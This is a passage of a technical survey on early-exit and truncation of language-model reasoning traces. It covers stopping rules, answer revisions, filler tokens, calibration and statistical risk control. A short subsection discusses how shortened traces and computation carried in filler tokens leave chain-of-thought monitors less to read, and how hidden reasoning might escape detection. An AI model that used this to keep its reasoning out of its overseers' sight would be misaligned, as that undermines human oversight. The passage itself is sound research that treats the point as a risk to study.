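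In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) show how large the gap can be between the gain from an oracle, which picks the best stopping point in hindsight, and the result of a working rule. In one of their examples, a model correctly found that an expression could take four distinct values, then set out to check all 14 possible arrangements and answered 14. To count such cases, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker after every sentence in traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On the AIME, the oracle recovered 61% of the failures and used 44% fewer thinking tokens.

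Their working rule, ThinkBrake, compares two probabilities at the end of each sentence. One is the probability of the end-of-thinking marker, and the other is that of the likeliest token that would continue the reasoning. For the Qwen3 models, ThinkBrake stops when

$$\log\frac{P(\text{likeliest continuation})}{P(\text{end-of-thinking marker})}\le 0.1$$

The model stops once continuing is no more than about 1.1 times as likely as stopping. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this rule cut thinking tokens by about a third, but accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025.

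If the oracle experiment had the same baseline, recovering 61% of the failures would have raised AIME accuracy by about 14 points, whereas the working rule lowered it by about 12. Badly timed stops could lose more answers that the model would have got right than early stopping could recover from the failures.

Larger models had better results but saved a much smaller share of their thinking tokens. Qwen3-14B gained 6.2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 3.4 on AIME 2025, using 6–7% fewer thinking tokens. Qwen3-32B gained 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and stayed level on AIME 2025, using 4–6% fewer.

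### How often do models revise an answer they have written?

An answer that a researcher forces from a prefix may never appear in the model's own reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted only the candidate answers that models wrote in their traces. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used another language model to find every candidate answer. People checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% to be correctly identified.

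Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. That figure includes reflections that repeated a wrong answer, so it doesn't mean that the answers were right. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

A trace can contain several reflections but needs only one correction, so the share of corrections among reflections understates their effect on accuracy. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared the first candidate in each trace with the final answer. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Corrections therefore slightly outnumbered late mistakes for every model. The accuracy gain measures *L* − *G* for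 a cut at the first candidate, assuming that the model then gives that candidate as its answer.

That assumption held in a selected set of traces. When the researchers cut correct traces after a candidate answer and had the original model finish its reply, it gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. However, they had kept only traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, and these are unusually stable.

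Kang and colleagues then built a method that stops reasoning once a few plausible candidates have appeared. It saved 24.5% of reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. If that means percentage points, the loss could be most of the accuracy gained from reflection. In their traces, models also reflected more on easier problems and reached their first candidate later on harder ones. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from problems where there is little to correct after the first candidate.

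These figures are not directly comparable with the harmful rates of 20% to 33% in *Thinking Past the Answer* because the two studies count different things. Forcing an answer after every line can produce right answers that the model had only half worked out and would not have proposed. It therefore finds many more changes of answer than a reader would see in the trace. A rule that waits for the model to state an answer avoids most of this instability but gives up the savings from stopping earlier.

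Cutting reflections from training traces can also make the trained model less accurate. Kang and colleagues trained two models on correct traces cut at the first candidate answer, and trained other copies on traces cut at the sixth. Both sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with longer traces covered about half as many questions, but the models trained on it were still 4.05 points more accurate on average. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better corrections for only 0.3. This suggests that the models learned something about solving problems from the extra text, even though it had rarely changed an answer in the original traces.

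### Does correctness really fall, or do the answers just vary?

Nguyen and colleagues used their ten stopping methods to estimate how often further reasoning undoes a right answer. When one method stopped a trace with a right answer, they recorded what share of the methods that stopped the same trace later got it wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, this share was 0.83% on AIME 2026, 3.62% on MATH-500 and 13.33% on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B, it was 1.57% on MATH-500 but 20.59% on HaluEval, a factuality test with only two possible answers.

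A high share of right answers that later turn wrong doesn't prove that the reasoning got worse. If a model has a 60% chance of being right wherever it stops, regardless of its earlier answer, then 40% of its right answers will be followed by a wrong one even though its accuracy stays the same. This matters most on tests with few answer options, where an early answer is often right by luck.

To separate decline from chance, the researchers chose stopping points at random and drew eight answers at each. Let $\hat p_a$ be the share of right answers at point *a*. With *K* points in a trace, they computed the average drop over all pairs of an earlier and a later point, counting a rise as zero:

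$$A=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\max(\hat p_a-\hat p_b,\,0)$$

Suppose the model gives four right answers out of eight at one point, eight at the next and six at the last. Accuracy drops only between the last two points, by 0.25, so *A* is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The researchers then fit the closest sequence that never falls, which here is 0.5, 0.875 and 0.875. Simulated answers from that sequence would show an average drop of about 0.02 by chance, which leaves about 0.06 that chance doesn't explain.

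Across the settings that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the excess averaged 1.17 percentage points and was highest, at 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, another factuality benchmark. Average accuracy still rose with more reasoning. So correctness sometimes falls as a trace continues, but much less than raw counts of changed answers suggest. The average could come from many traces getting slightly worse or a few getting much worse, which would call for different stopping rules. The test also covered only some models and a sample of problems, because a single trace could require up to 512 answers.

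### Three kinds of failed exit

Nguyen and colleagues sort the failures of stopping methods by what happened in the rest of the trace:

- An exit is too early if the method stops before the model has reached a reliable answer.
- In a reasoning collapse, the method lets the model continue past a right answer, and no later tested point gives a right answer again.
- A trace is noisy if its answer switches between right and wrong at least ten times.

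Only the early exits lose a correction in the usual sense. A collapse results from stopping too late, so a more cautious stopping rule could make collapses more common.

For most methods, stopping too early caused the largest share of failures on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. This was especially true of TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop, and less so of DEER, Answer Convergence and EntroCut. Collapses and noisy traces caused fewer failures overall, though methods often failed on them. Raising the threshold should therefore help most methods more than it hurts them, but it won't help on traces with no stable right answer.

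The Answer Convergence result fits poorly with *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, which reports a high rate of wrong stops when the rule relies on agreement. As with DEER, how often the rule checks and how it draws trial answers may matter as much as the signal it uses.

### Searching for the shortest prefix that works

A developer preparing training data may want the shortest prefix from which the model still gives the right answer. Testing every prefix of a 200-sentence trace could take 200 forced answers, while bisection takes about eight. The program tests the midpoint, then searches the first half if the answer is right or the second half if it is wrong, and repeats until one point remains.

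Binary search for the shortest sufficient chain of thought is reliable only if correctness is monotonic, meaning that once a prefix gives the correct answer, every longer prefix does too. Nguyen and colleagues point to methods that depend on this assumption. TALE explicitly assumes it for a binary search over token budgets, and Efficient Long CoT Reasoning uses bisection to find the shortest valid prefix.

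Here are three invented traces with eight possible cuts each, where R means that the forced answer is right and W that it is wrong:

| Trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (full) | Bisection returns | Shortest that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | W | R | R | W | W | W | R | R | 7 | 2 |
| B | W | W | R | R | W | W | R | R | 3 | 3 |
| C | W | R | R | W | W | W | W | W | none | 2 |

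In trace A, the program tests cuts 4, 6 and 7 and keeps seven-eighths of the text, when a quarter would have been enough. The prefix it returns works, so the error wastes tokens but doesn't reduce accuracy. In trace B, the search finds the right place to cut, but a developer who adds two steps as a safety margin gets a wrong answer at cut 5. Trace C contains a late mistake. The program tests cuts 4, 6 and 7, finds none that work, and misses both prefixes that would have corrected the answer.

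Sampling can also mislead bisection. If the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly at some early cut, one lucky answer makes bisection test only shorter prefixes. It may then return a prefix that gives the right answer less than a third of the time. To catch this, the developer can force several answers from the returned prefix and, if they disagree, test the longer prefixes one by one.

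## How can reasoning look unused and still matter?

If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model may not have needed the missing text, or the text may have had an effect that the test didn't measure. Text that doesn't affect a short answer can still be useful, for example by giving a reader something to check.

### Two steps with the same fact

Suppose each lamp costs $37 and the model has to find the income from all 72. In a longer trace, it works out 2,664 in step 9 and repeats the figure in step 12. With neither step to read from, it would usually get the multiplication wrong. Here are invented probabilities of a right answer:

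| | Step 12 kept | Step 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 9 kept | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Step 9 deleted | 0.98 | 0.30 |

When two steps contain copies of the same information, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a test that deletes one step at a time scores both 0. A developer who then removes every step that scored 0 loses both copies, and the probability of a right answer falls by 0.68.

Truncation avoids this mistake because it removes everything after the cut at once. A cut before step 9 deletes both copies of the figure and reveals the full loss. A cut between steps 9 and 12 deletes only step 12 and correctly shows no loss, since the prefix still contains the figure. That result holds only while the prefix stays intact. If the developer also deletes step 9 because step 12 repeats it, neither copy remains, and the answer suffers even though each deletion was harmless on its own. Anyone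 who combines truncation with selective deletion therefore has to test the combination.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür found this kind of dependence in real chains of thought. Their procedure deletes tokens from a chain, recomputing the scores of the remaining tokens before each deletion. On 1,000 school arithmetic problems, scores from the complete chain predicted later deletions less well than scores recomputed after part of the text had been deleted. The procedure's own recomputing gives the recomputed scores a built-in advantage, but both sets would have predicted equally well if deleting some tokens had not changed the ranking of the rest. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show how common such dependence is in long traces.

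### What an unchanged forced answer can hide

Scalena and colleagues located the commitment boundary by always taking the model's most probable answer after a cut. They acknowledge that a sentence can move probability from one answer to another without changing which is most probable. For example, a model might give 72 a probability of 0.97 and 70 a probability of 0.03 after the full trace, but 0.60 and 0.40 after a cut. The most probable answer is 72 both times. If the model instead samples at a temperature of 0.7, which the researchers used to generate their traces, it answers 70 less than 1% of the time after the full trace and about 36% after the cut.

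Their confidence check might not detect this. In the earlier lamp calculation, the halfway threshold was 0.595, so a fall in confidence from 0.97 to 0.60 would pass.

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the forcing prompt introduces the final answer and leaves the model only a blank to fill. Scalena and colleagues note that this pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. They used the same prompt after the full trace, so each comparison is between two forced answers. Suppose that after the full trace the model would have replied that the question is ambiguous, but the prompt made it give a number. If the prefix gives the same number, the test records no change, even though a user would have been told that the question is ambiguous. Someone testing a cut for real use should therefore compare the forced answer with the model's ordinary reply.

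The choice of traces can also make cutting the endings look safer than it is. Scalena and colleagues also left out traces from Qwen3-14B and Gemma that exceeded their hardware's memory. The longest traces are the most likely to be excluded this way, and they offer the largest savings. If they tend to come from hard problems, they may also contain more late corrections.

### Altering the tail instead of removing it

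Scalena and colleagues also tested what happens when the text after the boundary is wrong instead of missing. Using traces from gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, they picked a share of the numbers at random and shifted each by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they removed everything after the boundary and altered numbers before it. They then forced the model to answer and counted how often its answer still matched the original.

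| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives, tail altered | Answer survives, prefix altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

Removing the tail had changed none of these answers, but altering half the numbers in it changed 28% of the answers. A tail can therefore influence an answer when it is present, even if removing it would not change that answer.

One plausible reason is that the tail repeats the answer, and the model sometimes copies the last figure it reads. Repetition would also explain why light damage had so little effect. If an answer changed only when two particular numbers were both altered, it would change about 4% of the time when a fifth of the numbers are altered and 25% of the time when half are. The observed rates were 5% and 28%. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if many tails stated the result twice and one intact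 copy were enough to preserve the answer.

The gap between the two columns probably overstates how much more the early text matters. The model could still read an intact prefix when the tail was altered, but it had no tail to correct an altered prefix. Altering the prefix while keeping the tail would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also covers only one model on one competition.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", which normally describes a by-product with no effects of its own, but they warn against concluding that the text is useless to the model. The term fits the truncation result better than the corruption result. The corruption result matters when the tail is kept, because a model can make errors there on its own.

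### Tokens as room to compute

Reasoning text might help the model regardless of its content. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and at each layer it can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens in the layer below. Extra tokens before the answer therefore give it more places to compute and store intermediate results, even if they are only a row of dots (known as filler tokens).

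Filler tokens such as dots can't entirely replace written reasoning. When a model writes an intermediate result, such as 72, that token goes back in at the first layer, so the next calculation can use every layer again. A dot carries no result back, so however many dots there are, the longest chain of dependent calculations still has to fit into one pass through the layers. Filler should therefore help mainly with work that the network can do in parallel.

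In early tests of commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The tests covered common question-answering and mathematics tasks. Other researchers trained models to use special tokens as filler, including the "pause" tokens described in *Thinking Without Words* (2026).

More recent models gain from filler without special training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without a chain of thought. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a string of counting numbers before the answer. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

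Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in open-weight models. Their tasks included adding two numbers recalled from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and solving a short chain of equations.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of equations | 31% | 61% |
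| Kimi K2 | Chain of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Chain of equations | 31% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Adding two facts | 39% | 48% |

Kimi K2.5 is the only model in the table trained to reason, and the researchers suppressed its reasoning by giving it an empty thinking block. It could also write filler itself, and did so in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

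A model stores values for each token that later tokens can use. To test whether the model used the values stored at the dots, the researchers took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the values at one problem's dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, a similar swap changed the answer in about 35% of cases, though only 6% of cases produced the other problem's answer. Since the dots themselves were identical, the stored values must have contained information about the particular problem, and the model used it.

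Not every gain from filler has this explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the results depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of filler. With Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds helped in counting the variables in a piece of code, and none helped in multi-step arithmetic. In multiplication, some kinds hurt when the prompt had no worked examples but helped when it had ten. The gain on multiplication without examples remained even when the researchers stopped the filler tokens from using information from the question. The model can't have been working on the question at those tokens, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

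Some filler lowers accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote at length. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), padding tokens raised some models' scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, but using more than 64 badly hurt all but one of the models.

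Tests that alter a step but leave it in place can miss the benefit of filler. Suppose the check in the lamp trace helps only because it gives the model another dozen tokens in which to compute. Changing the check's numbers keeps those tokens, so its score could be near zero even though deleting it would hurt the answer. Truncation avoids this problem because it removes the tokens along with their content.

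None of these experiments shows that the end of an ordinary reasoning trace works as filler. They all made models answer without written reasoning, when extra tokens probably help most. A direct test would compare answers after the full trace, after a cut, and after the same cut with dots in place of the missing text. If the dots restored the answers lost to the cut, the tail would have mattered for its length, not its content. A developer might then be able to have a program replace a long tail with a few dozen dots. That would also be faster, because the network can process inserted text all at once but has to generate its own text token by token.

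### Measured losses beyond the short answer

A model forced to stop reasoning can continue reasoning in its reply. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often five models did this when the stop came at different points in the trace.

| Model | Signs of continued reasoning after early stops | After later stops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Nearly 50% | Still substantial, rising again towards the end |
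| Qwen3.5-9B | Considerable | Generally falling |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | A sharp peak | Falling rapidly |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 20% | Close to zero |
| gpt-oss-20b | Almost none | Almost none |

The end of a chain of thought can look unnecessary even when the model had to resume reasoning after the cut and write part of it again. The renewed rise in Qwen3.5-4B also means that stopping later doesn't always help.

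In most models, the detector flagged a large share of the cases only because of words such as "wait" and "actually". "Actually" can also appear in an ordinary reply. The detector would also miss a model that goes on calculating without using any of these words. Measuring the length of the reply would help catch those cases.

#### Code

Early exit can also damage long outputs, such as programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Nguyen and colleagues found that the entropy-based method EntroCut reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score from 53.0% to 38.5%. The score fell less on mathematics and science, from 82.1% to 74.1%. With the same model, the DTSR variant in the audit scored 34.2% on the programming problems, slightly below the model's 35.6% without reasoning.

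How much the score drops depends on the method used to cut the reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, PUMA lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, while saving 18% to 19% of the tokens. Its developers had raised the threshold for flagging repetition from 0.35 to 0.50 for code. Dynasor lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 8.8 points and used about three times as many tokens as full reasoning.

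These scores show only whether a program passes its tests. A program written after a shorter trace might pass but run more slowly or be harder to maintain, which none of these experiments measured. Scalena and colleagues also left out tasks in which a model uses tools or works through many steps, where there may be no single answer for the model to settle on.

#### Weaker support for correct answers

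A right answer may follow from a prefix that gives little reason to believe it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score how well the remaining reasoning supported the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. For each model, benchmark and method, they sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. Here are the changes for correct answers when DEER stopped the reasoning:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
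|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −18.9 | −5.6 | −10.3 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −3.6 | −6.5 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −4.5 | −7.2 | −7.5 | −27.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | −5.6 | −3.9 | −5.9 | −23.5 |

The three training-free methods in this comparison always lowered the average score for correct answers, although DEER tended to lower it least. TERMINATOR's results varied most. With TERMINATOR, the score fell by 73 points on TruthfulQA with Qwen3.5-4B, from 90.8 to about 18, but rose by 2.8 on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3.5-9B. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test, so a model can often choose the right option with hardly any written reasoning.

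Nguyen and colleagues argue that many of the weak justifications come from the model's limits rather than the early stop, because full traces fail in similar ways. Among outputs that scored below 50, the judge blamed insufficient derivation for the low score in 36% of full traces and 39% of those DEER shortened. But these percentages cover only the low-scoring outputs, and one group may have far more of those than the other. If 20 full traces and 200 shortened ones had scored below 50, the percentages could be the same even though weak justifications were ten times as common after a cut.

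PUMA's developers obtained a more favorable result for their own method, using GPT-5.4-thinking as the judge:

| Quality of the remaining reasoning | Full trace | PUMA | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.6 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Coherence | 41.5 | 57.5 | 37.9 | 46.9 |
| Conciseness | 15.7 | 40.2 | 19.1 | 25.0 |
| Justification | 51.8 | 54.8 | 46.7 | 46.5 |

The two studies are compatible. DEER weakened the justification in both, and Nguyen and colleagues did not include PUMA in their comparison of justifications. PUMA waits until the reasoning repeats itself, so it plausibly leaves more complete arguments. A judge may also find an argument easier to follow without the repetition, which would raise the score even though the cut added no support.

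A tail can help a reader even if it had no effect on the answer. The check that 72 − 24 = 48 may not show how the model arrived at 72, but it still gives us a reason to trust the sum. Someone who wants to verify answers may want to keep a check that a truncation test marks as removable. The judges' scores measure only this visible support. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the scores don't establish whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

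Singh and Hakkani-Tür warn that heavily pruned chains of thought may be hard to interpret even when accuracy holds up. Their procedure tended to keep equations and remove pronouns and other referring words early. Truncation at least leaves the remaining sentences whole.

### Conjectured losses

#### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Scalena and colleagues mention calibration as one thing the text after the boundary might improve, but they didn't test it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

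$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports 82% confidence every time, so its ECE is 0.02. If cutting the reasoning leaves every answer the same but raises the reported confidence to 95%, the ECE becomes 0.15. Comparing the answers alone would not reveal this change, but a company that sends low-confidence answers to a person for review would miss more of the errors.

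Research on calibration doesn't settle whether cutting the end of a chain of thought would help or hurt. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models became better calibrated as they reasoned, which suggests that stopping early might hurt calibration. But forcing the models to think for longer than usual did not reliably improve it, so the last part of a long trace may add little.

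However, more reasoning can also make models more confident in wrong answers. On questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini between low and high reasoning, and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The selection leaves out any question that deeper reasoning corrected, so overall calibration could still have improved. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports that larger reasoning budgets can raise confidence more than accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and problems designed as reasoning traps.

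In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), longer chains tended to have lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1, possibly only because hard questions lead to long chains. None of these comparisons measures confidence again after removing the end of a trace, so they can't isolate the effect of a cut.

If a system stops only when its confidence passes 0.95, nearly every stopped answer has a confidence above 0.95, so confidence no longer separates the safe answers from the doubtful ones. PUMA's developers showed in replay tests that many of those answers can still be wrong. The confidence that triggers a stop is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right, unless the developer recalibrates it on answers from stopped traces.

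#### Follow-up turns

Scalena and colleagues also suggest that the tail may support later turns of a conversation. A user might ask whether the model checked its total against April's sales, or what would change if the shop had sold 20 lamps in May. If the system keeps earlier reasoning, a model with the full trace can refer to its check. A model with the shortened trace would have to do the check again, or might wrongly answer that it had already done it. If the system discards the reasoning after each turn, the cut can affect later turns only through the visible reply. Scalena and colleagues did not measure either case. A developer could test both by asking the same follow-up questions after full and shortened traces.

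#### Monitoring

Some people read traces to check whether a model is reasoning dishonestly or planning something harmful, and some developers use another model as a monitor to do this. Cutting the ending gives a monitor less to read. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, a probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer well before a text monitor could. If a system stops the model as soon as the probe is confident, a reader may therefore be unable to tell from the trace what the model was going to answer. How much harder this would make it to detect misconduct is unknown, because the monitor only had to predict which of four options the model would choose.

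A shorter trace could also mean that more of the model's computation never appears in the text. Brauer and colleagues show that someone with access to the model's internal states can sometimes recover such computation. Their method recovered intermediate values from the filler positions with 82% to 94% accuracy. But their tasks broke down into a few known quantities, such as two atomic numbers and their sum, and a hidden plan may have no such simple parts to look for.

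## Can a stopping rule be guaranteed to be safe?

Using statistical methods called risk control, a developer can show, with a stated level of confidence, that a stopping rule will change at most a certain share of answers on problems like those used to test it. These methods don't identify which answers will change, so the guarantee applies to such problems as a group, not to any single one.

### A loss, a tolerance and a confidence level

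The developer first chooses a loss, which records whether stopping early went wrong on a problem. Each loss below is 1 if a certain kind of failure occurs and 0 otherwise.

| Effect of stopping early | Changed-answer loss | New-error loss | Wrong-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer becomes wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A wrong answer becomes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong answer becomes another wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
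| A wrong answer stays the same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A right answer stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changed-answer loss needs no answer key, because it only compares the early answer with the answer after the full trace. The new-error loss counts errors caused by stopping early. The wrong-answer loss also counts errors that would have occurred even with the full trace.

The risk of a stopping rule is its average loss over all the problems it will be used on. The developer sets a tolerance α, the highest acceptable risk, and an error level δ, the acceptable chance of approving a rule whose risk is above α. If both are 5%, the developer wants to be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%.

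To check whether a stopping rule is safe, the developer collects calibration problems, has the model write a full trace for each, and forces an answer at the point where the rule would have stopped. Each problem serves as a truncation test, and the guarantee is based on the number of failed tests.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a rule changes no answers in 100 calibration problems. Its true rate of changed answers could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* problems is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

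$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 problems the bound is about 3%, and for 300 it is about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/*n*.

If the rule changes *k* answers, the exact bound is the rate *p* at which a binomial count would be *k* or lower only 5% of the time. A simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin to the observed rate:

$$\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

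| Changed answers | Observed rate | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

Hoeffding's bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but its margin is the same whether failures are rare or common. The binomial bound has a smaller margin when failures are rare, because counts of rare failures vary much less from sample to sample.

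Both bounds assume that the calibration problems are a random sample of the problems the system will receive, and that the developer fixed the rule before looking at the results.

### Choosing among many thresholds

In practice, a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most tokens. A threshold that is slightly too risky has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a developer tried 20 of them, each on a separate set of problems, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. Testing them all on the same problems usually lowers that chance because their results overlap, but the chance can still be well above 5%.

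Learn-then-Test is a general procedure that corrects for this. It starts from the assumption that each threshold is unsafe, and calculates how likely so few losses would be if the risk were exactly α:

$$p_\lambda=P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le k_\lambda\big)$$

Here $k_\lambda$ is the number of losses with threshold λ. The developer approves a threshold only if this p-value is small enough. The simplest correction for testing several thresholds divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and both α and δ at 5%, a threshold with no losses would need 117 calibration problems to pass, compared with 59 if it were the only one tested.

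Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The developer orders the thresholds from most to least cautious before seeing any results, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with 300 calibration problems:

| Confidence required to stop | Tokens saved | Changed answers | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | 1 | under 0.001 | passes |
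| 0.98 | 15% | 4 | under 0.001 | passes |
| 0.97 | 24% | 7 | 0.016 | passes |
| 0.96 | 31% | 10 | 0.112 | fails |
| 0.95 | 36% | 8 | – | not tested |

The developer would use 0.97. The last threshold would have passed on its own, with a p-value of 0.034, but the testing had already ended. This strictness makes the procedure valid, because an unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

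The choice of test greatly affects the savings. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) certified a learned stopping rule in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with new errors limited to 5%. The rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average with the exact binomial test and a fixed sequence. Dividing δ among all the thresholds reduced the saving to 13.8%, and using Hoeffding's inequality with a fixed sequence reduced it to 0.9%. At a 5% tolerance, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 calibration problems even if there are no losses, and only the GSM8K sets were that large.

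### A stated confidence or an average

Learn-then-Test bounds the risk of the chosen rule with a stated confidence. Conformal risk control bounds the expected risk instead, averaged over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. For a loss of 0 or 1, it allows *k* losses in *n* calibration problems if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next problem as a loss. With 300 problems and a 5% tolerance, this allows 14 losses, while the binomial test at 95% confidence allows 8.

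Suppose 100 developers each calibrate a rule on their own sample. With Learn-then-Test, each has at most a 5% chance of getting a rule whose risk exceeds the tolerance, so we would expect no more than about five such rules. With conformal risk control, half of the rules could have a risk of 3% and the other half 7%, because the average is still 5%.

The standard form of conformal risk control also requires that loosening the threshold never turns a loss into a success on the same problem. Stopping rules can violate this because a model may switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back. Fixed-sequence testing remains valid then, but it may miss a threshold that would have saved more tokens.

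### Bounding the error of a probe

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, applied Learn-then-Test to probes. Their consistency probe estimates the probability *f* that an answer forced now would match the one at the maximum reasoning budget. The loss is the probe's error:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-f & \text{if the two answers match}\\ f & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

The procedure therefore doesn't directly bound the share of changed answers. If the rule stops only when *f* is at least 0.8, each changed answer adds at least 0.8 to the total loss, so an average loss of 5% would limit changed answers to 6.25%.

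The test as written has two problems. The binomial test is meant for losses that are 0 or 1, but this loss can be a fraction, so the stated confidence may not hold exactly. The formula also uses the same number for the tolerance and the error level. A setting of 0.05 means an average loss of up to 5% with 95% confidence, but 0.5, the loosest setting in the experiments, means an average loss of up to 50% with 50% confidence.

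The study used 1,000 difficult mathematics and science problems, with 500 for training the probes, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. On the test problems, the method reduced thinking tokens by up to 60% with little effect on accuracy. The consistency probe's error rate stayed close to its target at settings below 0.1, but a probe trained to predict correctness was overconfident. But with only 50 test problems, even no errors would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the error rate, so the test could not confirm a 5% limit.

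In one trace, the consistency score reached 0.72 when the model first found the right answer, fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.99 three steps after the answer first appeared. Wu and colleagues average the scores over ten steps to smooth out such swings.

AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 differed from the calibration data, and token savings on them were at most 20%. The consistency probe still mostly stayed within its target error, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for problems from a different source.

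### Giving up on problems that look unsolvable

A rule that waits until the model is confident can use the whole budget on a problem the model will never solve. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The upper one stops the model when it is confident, and the loss for this threshold is 1 if the answer at that point is wrong. A problem on which the model never reaches the threshold adds nothing to this loss, so a rule can meet a strict target by rarely stopping the model.

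The lower threshold stops the model when its confidence is not rising fast enough. The loss for this threshold is the share of the remaining checkpoints, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. If the rule stops the model with five checkpoints left and the model would have been right at three of them, the loss is 0.6.

The required confidence rises with the number of tokens written, *w*, out of a total budget *B*:

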